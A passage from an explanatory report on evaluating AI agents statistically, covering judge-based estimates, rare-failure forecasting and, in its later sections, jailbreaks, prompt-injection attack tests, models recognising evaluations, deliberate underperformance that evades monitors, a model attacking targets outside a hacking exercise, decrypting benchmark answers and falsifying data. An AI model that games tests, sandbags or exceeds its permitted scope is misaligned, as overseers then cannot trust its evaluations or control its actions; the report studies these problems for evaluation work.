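3. When c is the true chance, the average miss is 2c(1 − c) and the average squared error is c(1 − c), which is half as much. The squared error is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The measured results have a variance of b(1 − b), so the judge leaves at least 1/(2b) of that variance unexplained. Since b can't exceed 1, that is at least half.

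A better judge can reduce the number of real tests needed by more, up to a factor of 2/ε if it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model being evaluated. The bank's predictor was wrong about 13 scenarios and the agent failed 25, so ε is 0.52 and the limit is 3.8. This is an upper bound, and the most that predictor could achieve is 1.9.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that predictions will reduce the number of real tests needed. When failures are rare, a predictor that flags the right number of scenarios at random agrees with most of the real results, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests because its correlation with those results is zero.

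Dorner and colleagues also measured correlations on two sets of real results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbots' answers, it was always below two. The limit also applies to each subject separately. When Claude judged the slightly weaker GPT-4, the possible gain exceeded two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

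### From judging answers to predicting them

The proofs don't depend on whether the judge has read the answer, so the same limits apply to a predictor that guesses the result in advance. For the bank, a predictor can save more than half of the runs only if it is right more often than someone who assumes that the agent passes every scenario. If the agent passes 99% of the time, that assumption is right 99% of the time, so the predictor has to be right about more than 99% of scenarios. Predicting probabilities instead of passes and failures doesn't avoid this, because a version of the theorem covers probabilities too.

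A predictor will usually correlate less well than a judge because it has less information. But a run costs more than its grading, so cutting the bank's runs by a quarter could save more than cutting its grading by half.

### Small audits and misleading intervals

The assessor has to estimate the best weight from the audit sample, and with few real tests that estimate can do more harm than good. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when the weighted method, often called PPI++, beats the real answers alone. For normally distributed scores the correlation has to exceed

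1/√(n − 2)

That is 0.28 with 15 real answers and about 0.04 with 500. These figures are only a rough guide for the bank, because each of its results is either a pass or a failure.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. For evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, a popular kind of interval computed by resampling the data many times.

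Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its uncorrected scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when there is little noise.

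Chen and colleagues tested intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used a random 10% of the votes for each pair of models (41 to 49 votes) as the audit sample, and two language models judged the rest. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits. The weighted correction's intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

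Those valid intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The textbook interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been only 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed. The judges were not very good, and on one pair of models both were barely better than random guessing.

Chen and colleagues also tried the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which calculates the true rate from how often a judge is right about each kind of result. In the Arena test, the estimator's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, and with a random audit it is always less precise than PPI in large samples. Its advantage is that it can work without a random audit. The assessor used the same idea this way earlier to estimate a 10% failure rate in 600 scenarios that nobody had run.

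### Choosing which scenarios to audit

Most runs in a random audit go to scenarios that the predictor gets right. The assessor can instead give each scenario its own selection probability, πᵢ, and use the formula with πᵢ. The best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the predictor's expected squared error on that scenario.

Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives 1,000 risky-looking scenarios a 30% chance of failure and the other 9,000 a 2% chance. The expected squared errors are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, with square roots of 0.46 and 0.14. The assessor should audit about 133 of the risky scenarios and 367 of the others, instead of roughly 50 and 450. This reduces the variance by about a quarter.

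*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A small model predicted the verdicts of a more expensive one, and the researchers chose which comparisons to send to the expensive model. To reach a typical error of 5 points, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive model alone would have required. They had used earlier comparisons of other models to learn which ones to send. When they had to learn this from the first 200 comparisons instead, the gain was smaller. On ordinary data, choosing which comparisons to send was only slightly better than sending a random sample of the right size, partly because the small model's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors.

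The right size depends on the price of a prediction. If p is the share of scenarios to audit, c the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a run, and E the predictor's average squared error, their formula for a random audit is

p = √(c × E / (Var(y) − E))

The bank's audit gives E = 0.026 and Var(y) = 0.0475. If one run uses as much of the budget as 50 predictions, p is about 16%. The assessor's 10,000 predictions are then equivalent to 200 runs, which brings her total to 700 with the 500 real runs. Using that whole budget on real runs would give a margin of 1.6 points, while her actual mix gives 1.4. About 620 real runs and 4,000 predictions would use the same budget and give a margin of 1.35 points.

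Choosing the audit by risk can distort the estimate when the predictor is wrong. If the predictor rates a scenario as almost certainly safe and the assessor gives it only a 0.1% chance of selection, one failure there counts as 1,000 failures and raises the estimate by 10 points. If she gives it no chance, she will never find the failure. Every scenario therefore needs a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

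### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the audit sample is random, or at least if each scenario's chance of selection is known. Suppose the assessor audits the 500 cheapest scenarios, all of them short, and finds that the agent failed 1% of them, as predicted. She therefore leaves the predicted overall failure rate of 3% uncorrected, although the true rate is 4.8% because the predictor missed many failures in long scenarios. In tests on house-price data, Song and colleagues found that when answers were missing not at random, every method they tried was biased, including averaging only the real answers.

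A random audit can also lose its randomness by accident, for example if 20 of the 500 runs reach the time limit and give no result. The assessor can use Manski's bounds to check whether those 20 missing results could change the decision.

The predictor must also be independent of the audit results. If the assessor rewrites the predictor's instructions until it matches all 500 audited scenarios, the measured difference falls to zero, and the "corrected" estimate is just the predictor's own average, however wrong it is about the other 9,500. Song and colleagues found that reusing training data in this way made intervals too narrow. If she has no other data for improving the predictor, she can split the audit sample into, say, five parts. She tunes a predictor on four parts, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once to measure error.

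A correction measured on one system may not apply to another. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a small set of expensive ratings of one chatbot to correct a cheap judge's scores, then applied the same correction to other chatbots. The correction worked for a copy of the original, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. For a chatbot they had deliberately made unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high. A few new expensive ratings of that chatbot were enough to reveal the problem.

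The bank therefore needs a new audit after each update of its agent, and a small one may not be enough. If the predictor makes errors about as often as before, 100 runs of version 2 would measure the new correction only to within about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a predictor that has stopped working, but not to rule out a change in the correction larger than the bank's 1% limit.

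## Rare failures

The bank's audit could correct its predictor because the agent failed 25 of the 500 scenarios. A much rarer failure would probably not have appeared in the audit. Suppose the agent empties the account of a customer who asked for something else in one interaction in 10,000. That rate is far below the bank's 1% limit, but an agent that handles a million interactions a year would do it about 100 times.

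### Why accuracy misleads

A predictor that always answers "safe" is right about 99.99% of these interactions and never finds a failure. A better one might catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise a false alarm on 1% of the safe interactions.

| | Agent fails | Agent is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Predicted safe | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

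The better predictor is only 99.0% accurate, so an assessor who chose by accuracy would pick the useless one. About 111 of every 112 of its alarms are false, because 1% of the safe interactions is far more than 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

The alarms still help the engineer. If she tests all 10,089 flagged interactions, she will find 90 failures, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about one.

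### Why predictors miss the tail

Training usually minimises a predictor's average error, and rare failures hardly affect that average. Suppose 1,000 requests look alike to the predictor, and the agent always fails on one of them and never on the others. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is a 0.1% chance of failure for all 1,000, so the dangerous request gets the same low estimate as the harmless ones. The predictor could do better only by learning what distinguishes that request, and its training data may contain no such failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 interactions has a 37% chance of containing none.

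Squared error also penalises a cautious overestimate of the failure rate more than an underestimate that is wrong by the same factor. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are both wrong by a factor of 100, but the squared error of the higher estimate is 10,000 times larger.

For this reason, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, scored estimates by their ratio to the truth. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, the penalty is

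p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 3.6 for the high estimate and 94.4 for the low one. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is a problem because many methods return zero when they find no failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the assessor choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Both penalties require the true probability, so they can be used to compare methods in experiments but not to grade a forecast about the bank's agent.

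### Why an audit sample doesn't help

If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 500 random tests contain no failure is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. In that case, the predictor that always answers "safe" matches every test result, and the corrected estimate is still zero. In the other 5% of audits, at least one failure appears, and the estimate is 0.2% or more, at least 20 times the true rate. The correction is right on average over many audits, but no single audit of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate.

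### What a clean test can prove

Tests without a failure do set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 500 clean runs, the agent could still fail 0.6% of the time, or 60 times as often as 1 in 10,000. After 300, the limit is 1%. That is lower than the 1.3% from Wilson's interval because the rule of three limits the failure rate only from above.

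The table shows how many clean runs the assessor would need, with the cost at the fees that *WebArena-Pro* reported for its tasks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $166 to $800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $16,600 to $80,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1.7 million to $8 million |

A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 runs. Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than ruling it out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

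An agent can easily have more interactions in deployment than an assessor can feasibly test. The assessor needs three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent will cause fewer than one failure on average in its next million interactions. Replaying conversations has the same problem, since the audit by Williams and colleagues could miss new misbehaviour that appeared in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

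The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If the assessor runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent nearly always handles a given scenario the same way, the 30,000 results give her little more information than 300 runs would. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that such dependence can make 2,000 observations only as informative as a far smaller number of independent ones.

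The number of faults in a system doesn't show how often it will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. For the same reason, the number of failures people find by searching doesn't show how often customers will be harmed.

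### Forecasting from near misses

A record of 1,000 passes gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, instead measure how close each query comes to causing a failure. A language model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries:

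1. Draw a test set of queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher. In a test set of 1,000, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
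4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, almost whatever the measurements are. Similarly, the highest of many measurements tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above x is

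S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

The constants μ and β set the Gumbel distribution's position and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and S is almost equal to ε, so log S is close to −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues suggest they might, by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and then test whether the forecasts work.

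As a hypothetical example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. This tenfold drop in S divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, each further tenfold drop divides it by 1.5 again. The forecast for the worst query is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, among 100,000. So although no test query had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

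Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They fitted the line to test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the results for much larger sets. They compared this with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of 10.

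| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. The log-normal method relies mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones. Its forecasts of the share of dangerous queries even got worse with larger test sets.

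An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Accuracy also depends on the size of the test. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

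Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, but useful instructions needed a probability of around 1% to show up in 100 answers, which left less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

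The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, so these results don't show how accurate the line remains over billions of queries. A high forecast would give the bank good reason to delay a release, but a low one is too uncertain to justify approval.

### When the tests miss a kind of query

The line can describe only the kinds of query in the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million queries and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million queries would probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's scores on common queries do little to predict its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can predict these failures.

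One test of the forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic, with 11 language models and 44 prompts in each test set. The score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

The error can also run in the opposite direction. With ten points and the usual way of estimating S, random variation tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low only 34% of the time. Forecasts were also too high on average for most of the other scores that Schwarzer and Niekum took from real conversations, such as the length of replies. An assessor therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

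Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until its worst failures lie close to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But when they trained without a safeguard against added risk, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, and the forecast still improved because a model that fails readily is easier to forecast. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The bank would also have to assess a retrained agent as a new system.

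### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach, importance sampling, is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared it with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's internal activity and uses it to estimate the probability of rare outputs. For three very small language models, they estimated how often random text would make each one produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities, which they found with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

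Importance sampling can still fail by returning zero when the search finds no input that causes the rare output. Parulekar and Liu developed an activation-based method to reduce this problem. It usually beat the best earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the earlier method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. For a failure that empties accounts, the bank might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

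Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They first showed how much a single answer can hide. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by

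(probability of the answer from the real model) / (probability from the copy)

Suppose the copy gives harmful answers to a request 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the real model. If 100 of 500 answers sampled from the copy are harmful, the estimated rate for the real model is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In experiments, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the bank probably doesn't have.

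Harmless-looking rewrites of a request also changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an assessor who tests only one version of each scenario may miss the dangerous one. However, estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well.

Kim and colleagues found that failures often cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and counted a failure when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the same fraction, 2/7. Their method learned to sample such inputs more often and needed up to 156 times fewer runs for an equally precise estimate. But it needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers left out cases in which failures were too rare to study.

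Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only a model's prompts and replies and approaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might keep the worst 10% of prompts, generate similar ones that are at least as bad, and repeat. If 20% of the prompts cross the final threshold after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. As few as 200 runs were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long replies. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

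Importance sampling and the staged method both work by producing more failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, so the bank could try these methods only on simulated accounts.

### The assumption that future queries resemble the tested ones

To forecast from any of these estimates how the system will perform for customers, the assessor has to assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, or that she knows how to reweight the results to match the distribution of future queries. Zhao makes the same point about reliability in general. Two customers can use the same software and see different failure rates because they ask for different things.

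A small change in how a system is used can greatly increase a low failure rate. Suppose the bank adds a new kind of payment that makes up only 0.1% of requests, and the agent empties an account in 10% of them. That adds 1 failure in 10,000 interactions, roughly doubling the original rate, and even a million clean tests from before the change would not have revealed the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

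They also tested this kind of change in the password game by fitting the line to the mildest type of prompt and forecasting results for other types. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries change. This could help the bank notice a gradual shift in what its customers ask. It protects less well against people who search for failures, since they can change their queries as soon as they see how the agent responds.

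## Adversarial users and systems that behave differently under test

Ordinary customers send the bank's agent dangerous requests only by accident, but fraudsters search for them and keep trying until one works. The agent's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from fraudsters, which depends on the worst input they can find with the time and skill they have.

### How a search finds the predictor's mistakes

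Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a request for a forbidden transfer, and the agent would obey 10 of them. A predictor identifies 9 of the 10 with no false alarms, and the bank blocks those 9. The predictor is right about 99.9% of wordings, but one dangerous wording remains among the 991 the bank allows.

| Different wordings tried | Chance of finding the dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
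| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 991 | 100% |

A customer who uses one of these wordings will almost never trigger the failure, but a fraudster who tries them all always will. Every successful attack uses a wording that the predictor wrongly rated safe. The table assumes that the fraudster guesses blindly, and one who learns from the agent's replies would need fewer tries.

An attacker who keeps trying can defeat an agent that rarely fails. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while working. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. That is below the bank's 1% limit, but a fraudster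 who made 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Cheap tests of resistance to attack

Thorough attacks take a lot of computing, so *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) looks for tests that need less computing and predict how those attacks will turn out. The team attacked 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Six known attack methods produced 727 variants of each request, for a total of more than 7 million attempts. A model failed a request if any variant got a harmful answer.

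The full set of attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one high-end chip, or six days per model. The simplest low-compute test sends each harmful request once, unaltered, and takes about five minutes per model. The highest rank correlation between low-compute tests and the full set was 0.97 (0.94 in an earlier version of the paper).

That is good enough to make a shortlist. Beyer and colleagues also made several versions of one model by varying how long they trained it to resist attacks. The quicker tests ranked these versions well, so a developer could use them to choose which versions to put through the full six-day test. The unaltered requests gave the best ranking only with 50 or more prompts, because robust models rarely answer a plain harmful request and a smaller test often finds no failures.

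The failure rates differed greatly, however. Unaltered requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except against models that the full set broke almost every time. Unaltered requests can therefore rank models correctly while greatly underestimating their failure rates, as happened with the three agents the bank compared. A model that fails on 0.3% of unaltered requests might fail 30% of the time under the full set.

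Even the full set of attacks can't certify a model, because the researchers chose its methods and settings in advance. An attacker can invent a new method or design one for a particular model's defences. A developer can also train a model against the known methods, which might improve its results on the faster test without stopping other attacks. The models tested were small, and Beyer and colleagues want further checks on larger models and other attacks.

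A fixed set of attacks can also favour newer models. OpenAI built its fixed set using attackers instructed to break its earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse than Astra. It took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, to check whether that training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also ran attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra also did better than earlier models against these adaptive attackers, which is better evidence than the fixed set, although the attackers were still OpenAI's own.

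### How expert effort changes the result

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These techniques override a system's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. But finding one for biological misuse took the experts 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier.

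Suppose experts need 1 hour to jailbreak the older model and 40 hours to jailbreak the newer one. An assessor who stopped after 20 hours of expert attacks would record the newer model as secure, although 50 hours would break both. A finding of "no jailbreak found" therefore means little unless the assessor also reports how long people searched and how skilled they were.

Better safeguards on one system don't show that another is equally hard to break. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the time experts needed to break safeguards had increased only for certain models and kinds of request. In 2026, AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Their technique worked on every malicious query that OpenAI had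 supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The estimates of a predictor trained on past attack tests depend on how much effort went into those tests. If experts spent 10 hours attacking each source system, the predictor estimates what they would find in 10 hours on the new one. Someone trying to steal from bank accounts has good reason to spend longer, and may find more than the predictor estimates.

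### When the system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make even the measured answers misleading. Suppose the bank's agent makes a forbidden transfer in 0.5% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 3% of all other cases. If it recognises 80% of the assessor's scenarios, she will measure a failure rate of 1%, while the rate for customers will be 3%.

A predictor trained on her test results would learn the 1% rate. Her audit sample would show the same rate because its answers also come from tests, and a larger audit would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

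Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models read 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and judge which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers outscored that developer's older ones.

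Such scores depend on how researchers ask. Questions that revealed one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another, so a low score may only reflect a poor choice of question. Scores also depend on which real conversations are used, because every model tended to rate those written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to address both recognition and its effect on behaviour. The forum writer cheema (2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier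 models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and an assessor would need both to correct a failure rate.

The Astra card has a similar problem. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

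Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested has little effect on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports only modest effects on behaviour, although the model's internal activity appeared to differ between tests and real use.

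*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to a prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate, that of Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, an assessor who had checked Fable 5.1 and expected 5.2 to respond to being tested in the same way would have been badly wrong.

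Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse behaved or more capable than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 60 runs are weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers, so its score didn't measure only its ability to search.

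XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in tests by both Anthropic and AISI. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A predictor fitted to those results would forecast good behaviour in either case, but users have reason to expect it in actual use only if improved training was the cause.

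Some evaluators respond by withholding results. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic didn't publish full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Withholding untrustworthy results is sensible, but the gaps it leaves in the public record are concentrated among the systems whose behaviour under test is hardest to interpret, so a researcher who filled them using other models' scores would be guessing.

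### Deliberate underperformance

In a test of dangerous skills, a system looks safer if it does badly. Suppose three versions of an agent could each solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately solve only 20%. A predictor that relies on their scores will predict about 20% for a fourth version. If the fourth version could also solve 60% but deliberately solves only 20%, its measured score will agree with the prediction, and both will understate its skill by about 40 percentage points.

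OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no deliberate underperformance. The same card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling its visible reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected, which makes the lack of findings less reassuring. The person-fit statistic is a separate check, but it can miss a system that lowers its performance evenly.

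Open refusals are easier to handle than deliberate wrong answers. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI says it counts refusals in some dangerous-skill tests as successes, to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Manski's bounds use the same reasoning. This scoring doesn't help with a model that gives wrong answers on purpose, because those answers still count as failures.

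A measured answer can come from a different system than the one being tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt in its own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. Claude Code, a coding tool that some evaluators used, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A researcher who overlooked those entries would add Opus 4.8's answers to the table as Fable 5's, and the mistake would carry over into any prediction based on that table.

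### When the supplier shapes the prediction

Once a system can be approved based on predictions, its supplier has a reason to influence the information the predictor uses. The supplier can publish only its best scores or write documents that describe plans as if they were established practice. Claude's estimates of other systems' scores depended almost entirely on the systems' names, so a supplier could also name its agent after a family of models with a good reputation. Under the EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, it could compare its model with whichever approved model is most convenient.

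Like the fraudster, a supplier can search for a predictor's errors and exploit them, and it can do so without lying about anything. Suppose it trains 20 versions of an agent, all with a true failure rate of 1.8%, and submits the one with the lowest predicted rate. If the predictor is unbiased and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the lowest of the 20 predictions will average about 0.9%. The chosen agent appears to meet the bank's limit, but its true failure rate is still 1.8%.

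Outside assessments already depend on information from developers. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, the independent evaluator METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also had 10 business days to run a few tests. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

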